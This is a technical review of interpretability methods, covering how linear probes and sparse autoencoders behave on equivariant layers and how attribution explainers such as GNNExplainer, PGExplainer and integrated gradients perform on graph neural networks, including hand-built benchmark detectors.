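Concept probes are unreliable on equivariant layers because the activations rotate or permute with the input. If the property of interest doesn't depend on orientation, a linear probe can use only a small part of each activation vector, and it can fail even when the rest of the vector encodes the property. A related problem is that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may learn the same feature several times, once for each orientation.

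### What averaging leaves for a linear probe

Write $gx$ for the transformed input and $h(x)$ for the activation vector, so that equivariance means $h(gx) = \rho(g)h(x)$. Suppose the label is the same for every version of an input, as "contains a shoe" is, and the training data include all versions equally often. A linear probe with weights $w$ gives a transformed input the score

$$w^{\top}h(gx) = w^{\top}\rho(g)\,h(x) = \big(\rho(g)^{\top}w\big)^{\top}h(x).$$

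The probe with weights $\rho(g)^{\top}w$ therefore scores each original input exactly as the first probe scores its transformed version. Both probes have the same average loss, since the data contain both versions equally often and with the same label. Now average these weights over the whole group. The usual training losses, squared error and cross-entropy, are convex, so the loss of the averaged probe can't exceed the average of the losses. The averaged probe does at least as well as the one we started with, and its score is

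$$w^{\top}P\,h(x), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\rho(g).$$

The matrix $P$ averages each activation vector over its orbit. This projects the vector onto the *fixed subspace*, the part of activation space that no transformation changes. The best linear probe for an invariant label needs only that subspace.

Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues (2021), in *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations*, proved a version that doesn't depend on how often each orientation occurs. A linear classifier can separate cats from dogs in every orientation if and only if it can separate the averages of their orbits. They also calculated how much this restricts the classifier. Take $n$ objects with no special relationship to one another, and let $N_0$ be the dimension of the fixed subspace. The fraction of all yes-or-no labelings that a linear classifier can get right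 in every orientation is

$$f(n, N_0) = 2^{1-n}\sum_{k=0}^{N_0-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

This equals 1 up to $n = N_0$ and falls to one half at $n = 2N_0$. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on an 8-by-8 grid has 4,096 activations, but its fixed subspace has only 64 dimensions, one for each channel's average over the grid. A classifier can therefore fit only half of all labelings of 128 objects, whereas using the number of activations as $N_0$ would put that point at 8,192 objects. Farrell and colleagues checked the formula on VGG-11, a trained image classifier, after making its convolutions wrap around at the edges. They fitted classifiers to 100 random labelings of 20 images while varying the number of channels, and the success rates matched the prediction.

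These limits don't apply during training if all the photographs are upright. A probe can then score well by using coordinates outside the fixed subspace, but its answers may change when someone rotates a photograph.

### Irreducible representations and Schur's lemma

In suitable coordinates, every matrix $\rho(g)$ splits into the same diagonal blocks, so no transformation mixes coordinates from different blocks. A block that can't be split further is an *irreducible representation*, or irrep. The simplest is the trivial irrep, a single coordinate that never changes. The matrices of every other irrep average to zero over the group, so an invariant linear probe has one usable dimension for each copy of the trivial irrep.

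Cohen and Welling work this out for a 3-by-3 image patch under the group D4, the eight rotations and reflections of a square. The nine pixel values split into three coordinates that never change, two that change sign under some transformations, and two pairs that rotate and reflect like two-dimensional vectors. The unchanging coordinates are the centre pixel, the sum of the four edge pixels and the sum of the four corner pixels. An invariant linear probe on the patch can use only these three numbers.

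Schur's lemma is the general rule behind this. Under the lemma, a linear map that respects the symmetry must be zero between different types of irrep. *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (Veefkind and Cesa, 2024) uses this fact to discard weights in equivariant networks. Cohen and Welling compare the restriction to the rule against adding metres to seconds. An invariant label has the trivial type, so a linear probe that respects the symmetry must give zero weight to features of every other type.

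The lemma also covers labels that rotate, such as the force on an atom. The best linear probe for a force uses only the vector features. As *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, an equivariant linear map may mix channels but has to treat all components of a feature identically, so each vector feature gets one weight shared by $x$, $y$ and $z$. *Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate* (2026) gives the example of a layer with two scalars, two vectors and one five-component feature, 13 numbers in total. An unrestricted linear map between two such layers would have 169 weights, but an equivariant one has only 9. An invariant linear probe on this layer could use only the two scalars.

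### A rotating vector and a reordered graph

Suppose the activation is a vector in the plane with length $r$ and a random direction $\theta$, so that $h = (r\cos\theta,\, r\sin\theta)$. Half of the inputs have $r = 1$ and half have $r = 2$. Both coordinates average to zero at either length, so the best linear prediction of the length is 1.5 for every input, the same guess we would make without seeing the activations. But $h_1^2 + h_2^2 = r^2$ is always 1 or 4, so a probe that can use squared coordinates makes no mistakes.

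*Learning Long-Range Representations with Equivariant Messages* (2025) describes a molecular network that itself computes the norms of its rotating features to obtain invariant information. The next step of such a model may depend on the quantity that a linear probe failed to find.

Lengths do not capture every invariant. If two arrows rotate together, the angle between them also stays the same, and recovering it requires their inner product. In three dimensions, three arrows can form a right-handed or a left-handed set. Rotation preserves this handedness, but a set and its mirror image have the same lengths and inner products, so even a quadratic probe cannot distinguish them. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, note that a quantity of this kind requires combining at least three vectors.

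Renumbering the nodes of a graph limits a linear probe in the same way. Let a graph have $n$ nodes with vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, and let a probe have separate weights $w_u$ for each position in the list. Averaging over all $n!$ orderings replaces every $w_u$ with their mean $\bar{w}$, and the score becomes

$$\sum_{u} w_u^{\top}h_u \;\longrightarrow\; \bar{w}^{\top}\sum_{u} h_u.$$

For a graph with 20 nodes and 32 numbers per node, a probe on the pooled vector has 32 inputs instead of 640. Pooling can remove information the probe needs. For example, node values 1 and 3 have the same sum as 2 and 2, so no linear probe on the sum can detect whether the two nodes are equal. A probe that also receives the sum of squares can, because those sums are 10 and 8.

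A probe that predicts a property of one atom from that atom's own vector doesn't have this problem, because renumbering the atoms reorders their vectors without changing them. If the vectors also rotate with the molecule, the limit that rotation imposes still applies.

A failed linear probe on an equivariant layer is therefore not evidence that the information is absent. A fairer test would fit a simple probe to invariant quantities computed from the layer, such as norms and inner products. A very flexible probe would also avoid the linear probe's limit, but it could compute the property from scratch, so its success would be weaker evidence about the layer.

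### Orientation that survives invariance training

Probes can also find information that training was supposed to remove. In *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks*, Ali, Liò and Vicary (2025) trained an encoder on handwritten digits with a penalty for responding to quarter turns. A linear probe still identified which of the four rotations had been applied to a digit, with an accuracy of 60.6%, against 25% for guessing. The averaging argument doesn't rule this out, because the label here changes with the rotation.

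They also prove that we should expect this. Suppose a finite group acts on the inputs, the encoder is a smooth (technically, analytic) function trained by gradient descent, and its output has enough dimensions. Then, unless the architecture makes it impossible, the encodings of all transformed versions of a training input are linearly independent with probability 1. The output space of an approximately equivariant encoder therefore contains every irrep of the group, including those that carry orientation. The penalty shrinks these components, but only an architecture that is invariant by construction eliminates them. As with any probe, being able to decode orientation doesn't show that the model uses it.

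### Continuous rotations in networks for molecules

For molecules the relevant group is usually all rotations and reflections in three dimensions. Domina and colleagues studied the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which predicts energies and forces from the positions of atoms. Nothing in its architecture enforces rotational symmetry, so it learns the symmetry from randomly rotated examples. Instead of training probes, they measured how much of each layer's activation belongs to each irrep. They ran the model on a grid of rotated copies of a structure and split the average squared length of an activation vector $t$ into contributions from each irrep $\alpha$:

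$$\big\langle \|t\|^2 \big\rangle_G = \sum_{\alpha} B_{\alpha}(t, x).$$

An invariant linear probe can use only the trivial share, $B_{\text{trivial}}$. In PET this share is large because scalar components already dominate the hidden features before training.

The measurements also show the limit on linear readouts in a real model. PET's last layer is linear, so it can only strengthen or weaken components already present in the features. When the researchers trained the network to predict a component of the electron density that varies very finely with direction (angular order 8), the error stayed flat for 2,000 passes through the data, and the network ended up predicting zero everywhere. The input included the atoms' positions and types, which determine the density, but the features contained almost no component of order 8 for the last layer to use. Supplying the atoms' directions in a form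 that included angular patterns up to order 4 or 8 fixed the problem, but including patterns only up to order 2 did not.

A follow-up paper, *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026), gives each irrep of the target its own small nonlinear network before the linear readout. The features can then specialize in one irrep, so the readout no longer has to extract that irrep from a mixture.

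Domina and colleagues also refitted the linear readout with an extra penalty on how much its outputs vary across rotated copies of the same input, once those outputs are transformed back. For the stress output, the penalty halved the departure from exact symmetry and raised the prediction error by less than 1%. The same penalty would suit any linear probe on a network that is only approximately equivariant.

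### One feature, several dictionary entries

Suppose an image network's activations for a hook shape change when the hook turns. An SAE may then need a separate dictionary direction for each of the four quarter-turn orientations. Even if these directions point up, left, down and right in a single plane, two entries are generally not enough. *PairSAE* (2026) notes that SAEs for interpretability typically allow only non-negative coefficients, so "down" can't be a negative amount of "up". The dictionary then has four entries for one shape, with nothing to indicate that they are related.

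InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, contains a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles, according to earlier work recounted in Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024). As a curve rotates, one neuron's activation falls and the next one's rises. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) reports a similar effect in SAEs. When a handwritten digit moved across an image, a standard SAE kept switching between dictionary entries. The paper's alternative gives each entry a map of activations over the image instead of a single number. With this method, the same entries stayed active and their maps shifted with the digit.

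Gorton's *group crosscoder* represents a feature and its transformed versions with one dictionary entry. It joins the activations for all transformed versions of an image into one long vector, and trains a dictionary to reconstruct that vector from the activations for the untransformed image. Each entry has one block per transformation. Gorton applied the method to one layer of InceptionV1, using 16 rotations with and without a flip, for 32 blocks per entry. Comparing the blocks within an entry shows the feature's symmetry. A curve detector matched itself only after a full turn, while a line detector also matched after half a turn. Comparing two entries at every possible rotation of their blocks shows whether they are rotated versions of each other.

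When plotted by this measure, the entries formed clearer clusters (curves, lines, corners) than those of an ordinary SAE. The result is suggestive, but it comes from visual inspection of one layer in one model. The dictionary also grows in proportion to the size of the symmetry group.

### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the assumption behind SAEs, the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions, $h(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i$. Their revised version for data with symmetries is

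$$h(gx) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,\rho(g)\,d_i.$$

Transforming the input changes the directions $d_i$ but not the coefficients $z_i$. A hook is then one feature with one coefficient, and $\rho(g)$ accounts for its orientation.

The method has two parts, which they train separately. The first is an SAE whose encoder $E$ should give the same coefficients for every version of an input, and whose decoder $D$ reconstructs the activation for one standard version, $x$. They tried three losses:

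- The canonical loss, $\|h(x) - D(E(h(gx)))\|^2$, requires the SAE to reconstruct the standard version's activation from that of any transformed version.
- The latent loss, $\|h(x) - D(E(h(x)))\|^2 + \lambda\|E(h(x)) - E(h(gx))\|^2$, reconstructs only standard versions and penalizes differences between coefficients.
- The output loss has the same first term but penalizes differences between reconstructions, $\lambda\|D(E(h(x))) - D(E(h(gx)))\|^2$.

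Unlike a standard SAE's encoder, this one has a hidden layer. Erdogan and Lucic cite evidence that more expressive encoders find more interpretable features. Another reason for the hidden layer is that, by the averaging argument, a purely linear encoder with exactly invariant outputs could use only the fixed subspace.

The second part is a matrix $M$ that converts the standard version's activation into that of a turned version. If $g$ is a quarter turn, training minimizes

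$$\|h(g^p x) - M^p h(x)\|^2$$

over one to four quarter turns, $p$. One matrix thus covers all the rotations, and a second one handles flips. In an exactly equivariant network the architecture already determines these matrices, so there is no need to learn them.

$M$ maps a dictionary direction $d$ to $Md$, but a probe with weights $w$ has to become $M^{-\top}w$ to give the same scores. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress this difference for changes of coordinates in activation space in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, and it matters equally here. The two rules agree only if $M$ preserves lengths and angles, which Erdogan and Lucic's training doesn't require.

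The table shows how well a single linear map describes the effect of quarter turns of an image. It compares the fraction of variance in the transformed activations that the learned matrix explained with the result of assuming that the activations do not change.

| Images | Model | Learned matrix | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | Convolutional autoencoder | 0.993 | 0.176 |
| Synthetic shapes | Fully connected autoencoder | 0.998 | 0.668 |
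| Synthetic shapes | Vision transformer | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| Galaxies | ConvNeXT (convolutional) | 0.942 | 0.908 |
| Blood cells | DinoBloom (vision transformer) | 0.883 | 0.777 |

On the shapes, the learned map explained more than 97% of the variance for every model, even when flips were added. This strongly supports the hypothesis for the convolutional autoencoder, where assuming no change explains very little of the variance. The support is weaker for the vision transformer because its activations barely respond to rotation. On the blood cells, the map explained about 88% of the variance.

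### Better probes, worse reconstructions

The first test of the SAEs used artificial activations with known features. Erdogan and Lucic generated 16-dimensional vectors by summing features drawn from a set of 8, 16, 18 or 32, and transformed them with a matrix that restores the original vector after four applications. The baselines were ordinary SAEs, group crosscoders, and "archetypal" SAEs, which build each dictionary direction as a weighted average of real activations. They also tested wide versions of the ordinary and archetypal SAEs with four times as many dictionary entries, enough for one per orientation.

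As the number of features grew, the equivariant SAEs recovered the true directions and detected active features better than the baselines, but reconstructed the inputs less accurately. The trend was similar for orbits of 8, 16 and 32 versions. The researchers suspect that the ordinary SAEs learned directions that match no real feature but help reconstruct many different inputs. The toy data obey the revised hypothesis exactly, which favours the new method. The comparison shows that the method works when this hypothesis holds, but does not measure how often it holds in trained networks.

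The experiments on trained networks, where nobody knows the true features, tested whether probes could use what the SAEs had learned. The synthetic images contained shapes in four quadrants, and each of the 180 yes-or-no tasks concerned a shape's presence, orientation, position, or orientation and position together. The scores below are F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect. They are for rotations and flips combined, with eight active entries per input and probes trained on reconstructions from the 16 most relevant entries.

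| Task | Ordinary SAE | Wide ordinary SAE | Equivariant SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape present | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.857–0.861 |
| Shape in a given orientation | 0.551 | 0.553 | 0.824–0.836 |
| Shape in a given position | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.582–0.599 |
| Orientation and position | 0.406 | 0.445 | 0.597–0.616 |

The large gains are on tasks that involve orientation, and they probably overstate the quality of the learned features. To reconstruct a rotated image, the method multiplies by the power of $M$ that matches the rotation, which requires information about the rotation that ordinary SAEs don't have. With only one dictionary entry, the equivariant SAEs scored between 0.46 and 0.48 on orientation, while no ordinary or archetypal SAE exceeded 0.06. Training pushes that entry's coefficient to be the same in every orientation, so the orientation information must have come mostly from $M$. On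 tasks where the answer doesn't depend on rotation, such as detecting whether a shape is present, the advantage over the wide SAE is about 0.01, and the wide SAE does better on position.

The galaxy and blood-cell experiments avoid this difficulty because their labels are invariant and the probes used only the SAE coefficients. The probes sorted 10,000 galaxy images into four classes and 41,906 blood-cell images into 18 cell types. On both datasets, probes on equivariant SAEs were more accurate than probes on the other SAEs. On galaxies, they matched probes on the network's raw activations once they could use enough entries. Of the three losses, the latent loss gave the worst probes on galaxies but the best on cells.

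Ordinary SAEs were more accurate than equivariant SAEs at reconstructing the galaxy and cell activations and the vision transformer's activations on the shapes. On the two small autoencoders, the equivariant SAEs tended to reconstruct better than the baselines. Erdogan and Lucic conclude that reconstruction error is a poor main criterion for judging an SAE. Their galaxy results support this, since the equivariant loss with the best reconstructions gave the worst probes. Part of the gap in reconstruction may arise because a galaxy has no natural upright position, so an encoder that receives a rotated copy cannot infer which orientation counts as standard. In the toy model, choosing the standard versions at random made the results more variable and slightly worse.

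Higher probe accuracy also doesn't show that the features are faithful to the model. If a network treats a turned cell differently from an upright one, using the same coefficients for both hides that difference, much as averaging attribution maps over a group hides a model's asymmetries. An ordinary SAE with four separate entries may describe such a network more accurately, though less conveniently. Erdogan and Lucic report that probes on the raw activations often outperform probes on any SAE, and they use probing only to compare SAEs with one another.

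The method requires a finite symmetry group known in advance, and the largest group tested on trained networks is the eight rotations and reflections of a square. Erdogan and Lucic leave larger and continuous groups to future work, and there appears to be no SAE designed for continuous rotations yet. In a molecular network with vector features, a single feature can point in any direction, so no finite dictionary can have an entry for every orientation. Training an SAE on lengths and inner products would give each feature one entry, but the dictionary would contain no information about direction.

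## Attribution and probing in graph networks

A graph network takes node features and the edges between nodes as input, and an explanation may have to cover both. Researchers have built explainers specifically for graphs and have also applied gradient methods developed for images. The older gradient methods usually do as well as the graph-specific explainers or better, but changing only the last step of a network can make some of them no more accurate than chance. Probes transfer more easily, but message passing gives some nodes with different surroundings identical vectors, which no probe can distinguish.

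### Edges as inputs

A pixel can become slightly darker, but a chemical bond is either present or absent. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, give every edge a weight $\omega_{ij}$ that multiplies the message along it. The edge's gradient score is the derivative of the output at full weight:

$$a_{ij} = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega_{ij}}\right|_{\omega_{ij}=1}.$$

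Deleting an edge sets its weight to zero, and the deletion score is the resulting drop in output. This score can differ from the gradient score even in a linear network, because every layer reuses the same edge. Suppose the output depends on one edge's weight as $f = 2\omega + 3\omega^2$, where the squared term comes from information that crosses the edge in two different layers. The gradient at $\omega = 1$ is 8, but deleting the edge lowers the output by only 5. He and colleagues prove that the two scores agree in a linear network if each layer's copy of the edge has its own weight.

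Separate scores for each layer can also show the route that information takes. In one test, a four-layer network predicted how many steps each node was from the nearest infected node in a random graph. A search for the highest-scoring path through the layers recovered the true route in 99.07% of cases, compared with 91.12% for an earlier approximate method.

An edge whose features are all zero can be a different input from a missing edge. In GINEConv, a common type of graph layer, the message from node $j$ to node $i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j + e_{ji})$, where $e_{ji}$ holds the edge's features. If those features are all zero, node $i$ still receives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j)$. Integrated gradients with zero edge features as the baseline would therefore measure the effect of the edge's features, such as bond type in a molecule, but not the effect of the connection.

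The problem with deletion is that removing a bond can split a molecule in two or leave a carbon with too few bonds, and the model never saw such graphs in training. In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters even when the explanation is correct. They masked every edge outside the reference explanations and found that the model's internal vectors shifted clearly from those for the intact graphs.

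Part of the shift comes from the size of the messages. Multiplying a message by a mask value $\rho_e$ multiplies its squared length by $\rho_e^2$. If edge $e$ carries a share $\eta_e$ of the total squared length in a layer, masking leaves the fraction

$$1 - \sum_e (1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e.$$

If the messages are equally long, removing half the edges halves the total. The next layer then starts from smaller inputs, and the researchers found that the gap grew with depth. A drop in the output may therefore reflect weaker signals throughout the network as well as the loss of relevant evidence.

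Luo and colleagues propose replacing the message $m_e$ with $\sqrt{\rho_e}\,m_e + \sqrt{1-\rho_e}\,\epsilon_e$, where $\epsilon_e$ is a random vector of the same length as $m_e$. The random direction makes the cross term average to zero, so the expected squared length stays the same. This corrects the size of the messages, but a message that points in a random direction is also unlike anything in the training data.

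### Explainers built for graphs

GNNExplainer, introduced in 2019, looks for a small set of edges that is enough to produce the model's prediction. It gives every edge a mask value between 0 and 1, multiplies the messages by these values, and runs the masked graph through the trained network. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask $\Omega$ to minimize

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f(G_\Omega)\big) + \alpha\|\Omega\|_1 + \beta H(\Omega).$$

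The cross-entropy CE grows when the masked graph $G_\Omega$ no longer yields the original prediction $y$. The $\alpha$ term penalizes the sum of the mask values, and the entropy term $H$ pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The final mask values are the edge scores. The optimization starts from scratch for every graph.

PGExplainer avoids this repetition by training a small network on many graphs to do the scoring. For each edge, the small network takes the final-layer vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ of the nodes at its two ends and computes

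$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j]).$$

Training adjusts it until the high-scoring edges are enough to reproduce the model's predictions. Explaining a new graph then takes a single pass.

SubgraphX searches over whole subgraphs. It combines Monte Carlo tree search with approximate Shapley values, as Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. The search starts from the full graph and removes nodes to produce smaller candidates. It estimates each candidate's average contribution to the output across different combinations of surrounding nodes, and spends more time on branches that have scored well. It returns one connected subgraph and does not rank the nodes inside it.

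The gradient methods need much less adaptation. Saliency (the size of the gradient), input-times-gradient and integrated gradients produce a score for each feature of each node, and summing the absolute values of these scores gives one number per node. The same methods work on edge weights.

GNNExplainer is closer to gradient methods than its design suggests. In a one-layer linear network where three edges contribute $+5$, $+0.1$ and $-3$ to the score of the predicted class, keeping the first two edges and dropping the third gives that class the highest probability. The best mask is therefore $(1, 1, 0)$, which gives the large and the tiny positive contributions the same score. He et al. prove that in deeper networks, too, the best mask value for a single edge depends only on the sign of its gradient, provided that sign stays the same as the edge's mask weight goes from 0 to 1.

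They checked this on a one-layer network that predicts whether a node has more red or blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with a map that marks every edge with a positive gradient, compared with 0.85 on the four-layer infection network. They then trained three standard architectures with one to five layers on real data. Few gradients changed sign between full weight and zero when the networks classified nodes, but almost all did when they classified whole graphs, such as molecules, so the proof doesn't cover that case. The masks still resembled the positive gradients there, which He and colleagues attribute to the penalties that favour sparse, yes-or-no masks.

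GNNExplainer therefore gives a score of zero both to irrelevant edges and to edges that count against the prediction. Running it again with the opposite class as the target reveals the second group.

### Fourteen networks with known rules

When an explainer highlights an unexpected atom, the explainer may be wrong, or the model may have learned to rely on that atom. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński et al., 2026) removes this ambiguity by setting the weights of 14 graph networks by hand, so that each detects one chemical motif. One motif, Pattern 12, is a carbon with exactly one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to some other atom.

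The message from atom $i$ to atom $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i^{\top}W_{\text{from}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j^{\top}W_{\text{to}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(e_{ij}^{\top}W_e),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A message gets through only if the sender, the receiver and the bond all match. Each atom adds up its messages, and a negative bias sets how many matching neighbours it needs. Further layers assemble these pieces into larger ones, and the biggest network has seven.

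Matuszek and colleagues built every network with two alternative readouts. Let $p_u$ be the product of the final activations at atom $u$, which is positive only if all the required features are present there. The readouts are

$$r_1 = \max_u p_u, \qquad r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \prod_u \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p_u)\Big).$$

Both networks check whether at least one atom completes the motif. Each made no mistakes on millions of molecules from the PubChem database, including more than five million without the motif.

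The correct explanation is every atom in every copy of the motif. The researchers tested seven explainers on up to 10,000 molecules containing each motif, but used at most 100 for Shapley sampling and SubgraphX because they are slow. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen motif atom scores higher than a randomly chosen other atom. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They also measured average precision, for which guessing gives 0.343 here. The table shows averages over the 14 motifs.

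| Explainer | AUROC, max readout | AUROC, product readout | Precision, max readout | Precision, product readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.962 | 0.999 |
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0.962 | 0.343 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.816 | 0.812 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.404 | 0.404 |
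| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.402 | 0.404 |

Saliency and input-times-gradient fall from among the best methods to chance level when only the readout changes. With the product readout, the output is exactly 1 for any molecule containing the motif and stays at 1 when an atom's features change slightly, so the gradient is zero at every atom. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because its path starts from a blank molecule and passes through the region where the output rises from 0 to 1.

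The max readout causes a milder problem. The gradient flows back only from the atom with the largest $p_u$, so if a molecule contains two copies of the motif, one copy gets no credit. On Pattern 10, integrated gradients scored 0.870 with the max readout and 1.000 with the product readout.

GNNExplainer scored exactly 0.5 on every motif except Pattern 12. The researchers tried 50,000 combinations of settings on a single molecule containing Pattern 14, one of the simplest motifs, and none produced a correct explanation. They also replaced the products in the network with minimums to make its decision boundaries less sharp, but more than 11,000 further combinations failed. If GNNExplainer follows edge gradients, as He and colleagues argue, it probably fails for a reason similar to saliency's. A partly masked molecule falls below the network's thresholds, so the output and its gradient are both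 zero and only the penalty terms shape the mask.

Shapley sampling did well on average but often made small mistakes on large motifs. For Pattern 3, the largest, it ranked the atoms perfectly in only 3 of 22 molecules, though drawing more samples improved its results. These networks also suit deletion methods unusually well. Setting an atom's features to zero stops it from sending or receiving messages, which has the same effect as removing the atom, but this is not guaranteed in trained networks.

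On molecules without the motif, an explainer passed if it gave no atom an unusually high or low score. Explainers passed nearly every one of these tests, but any method that scores every atom zero would pass too.

### An atom that is partly present

Integrated gradients ranked the atoms imperfectly in 173 of 1,137 molecules containing Pattern 4, or about 15%. Matuszek and colleagues traced one of these errors through the network. The motif includes a nitrogen bonded to three carbons, but in this molecule the nitrogen is charged and bonded to a fourth carbon, a methyl group outside the motif. The network uses separate circuits for nitrogens with three and with four carbon neighbours, and one of its features detects the four-carbon case.

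Integrated gradients scales all the inputs by a factor $\alpha$ that goes from 0 to 1. Each message multiplies three scaled quantities together, so the feature's value is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3).$$

This is zero until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91. It then rises steeply, with all four carbons contributing, including the one outside the motif. The gradient for that outside carbon peaks at around $\alpha = 0.98$, and the carbon ends up with a higher score than two atoms in the motif.

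Removing that carbon completely doesn't change the prediction, because the circuit for three neighbours takes over. But when the researchers set its features partway between absent and present, the prediction fell to zero, probably because the partial signal was strong enough to switch off the three-neighbour circuit but too weak to complete the other. No real molecule contains a partly present atom, but every input between the two ends of the integrated gradients path does.

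The researchers then used this weakness to build a second detector for Pattern 12. They added a feature that is active at every atom with a neighbour, and passed the motif's signals through it for several layers. The predictions on real molecules stayed the same. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 test molecules with the original network but in only 7.6% with the new one, although its mean AUROC was still 0.97.

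Integrated gradients still satisfies the axiom that networks with equal outputs on every input receive equal attributions. The two detectors agree on real molecules, whose features are all 0 or 1, but not on the scaled molecules in between. The axiom therefore guarantees less than it seems to for inputs made of discrete parts.

It is also somewhat debatable whether the new scores are wrong, because the network uses the neighbouring atoms in its calculations even though they make no difference to the decision. WOMBAT's reference explanations describe the rule that a network implements, not every operation it performs, so they are better suited to explaining why a molecule was flagged than to reverse-engineering the network.

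Feng and colleagues address a different source of error, the numerical approximation of the integral. They designed a graph network that replaces ReLU with $z + \theta z^2$, so its output is a polynomial in the node features. With $L$ such blocks, the polynomial has degree at most $2^L$ and its derivative at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature with $m$ points integrates polynomials of degree up to $2m-1$ exactly, so $2^{L-1}$ gradient evaluations give the exact integral. A network with three blocks needs four. The method still depends on the choice of baseline, and its integration path still includes inputs with partly present atoms.

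### PGExplainer and the last layer

PGExplainer fails on most of the 14 networks because it can use only the final-layer vectors. In these networks, most atoms have final vectors of zero, including many atoms in the motif. A bond inside the motif and an irrelevant bond elsewhere can then both have the input $[0; 0]$, so the scoring network has to give them the same score, however it is trained.

PGExplainer's mean AUROC on pattern 12, which has only three atoms, rounds to 1.000, but it relied on a shortcut. The detector requires a carbon with both a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom. In the training molecules, nearly every carbon with the double bond also has the single bond, so the scoring network used only the double bond. It made mistakes on molecules containing a formyl anion, which has the double bond but lacks the single bond.

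Rewiring the detector changed PGExplainer's results, even though the detector still detected the same thing. PGExplainer ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule when the final layer was active only at the central carbon, but in only 5% of molecules when the final layer passed the signal on to the carbon's neighbours.

### A more conventional network

The multiplied messages in these 14 networks are unusual, so Matuszek and colleagues also built a detector from GINEConv layers. It checks whether a molecule contains both a bonded fluorine and a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen). All the explainers did much worse than the best had done before:

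| Explainer | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.788 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.708 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.708 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.708 |
| SubgraphX | 0.656 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.649 |
| PGExplainer | 0.500 |

Only saliency produced any perfect explanations, for 3 of 9,999 molecules. One cause of the failures is that this network represents oxygen as a vector of zeros, so replacing an oxygen with a blank atom changes nothing, and methods with a zero baseline give it no credit. Another is that the network checks only that the fluorine has a neighbour, so the neighbour's features don't matter. SubgraphX also has to give a connected explanation, but the fluorine and the carbonyl can be at opposite ends of a molecule.

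GNNExplainer tied with integrated gradients on this network but did far worse on the others. Matuszek and colleagues strongly caution against using WOMBAT to rank explainers. WOMBAT can show that a particular failure is possible and why it happens, but not how often it happens in trained networks.

### Results on trained networks

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared eight explainers on trained two-layer networks, using about two million explanations. The ten tasks covered nodes and edges, with both categories and numbers to predict. Their measure of faithfulness, *pertinence*, removes edges in the order the explainer ranks them and compares the output at each step with the output after removing the same number in random order. The score is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output more. Random rankings should score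 about 0.5, or somewhat less because ties count against the explainer. These are the scores for edges:

| Explainer | Node categories | Node values | Edge categories | Edge values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
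| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

GraphMask, like GNNExplainer, learns which edges it can erase without changing the prediction. Both scored near or below random on edges. GNNExplainer did much better on node features, scoring 0.90 on node categories, compared with 0.94 for the two leading methods. Nerini and colleagues recommend input-times-gradient as the default because integrated gradients takes roughly 100 times as long for a very small gain. They excluded PGExplainer and SubgraphX, which did not meet their criteria for software licences and for supported tasks and outputs.

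The gap between saliency and input-times-gradient probably comes from the sign of the gradient, since each edge in an unweighted graph has a weight of 1 and multiplying by it changes nothing. Saliency usually takes the absolute value, so it ranks an edge that counts strongly against the prediction as highly as one that supports it, even though removing the opposing edge raises the output. If GNNExplainer follows only the sign, it has a different problem, because a deletion test rewards ranking the largest contributions first and the sign doesn't show their size.

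The random order removes the same number of edges, so the comparison partly controls for the damage that deletion does to a graph. But removing edges that carry large messages shrinks the network's internal signals most, so an explainer that favours those edges may score somewhat higher for that reason.

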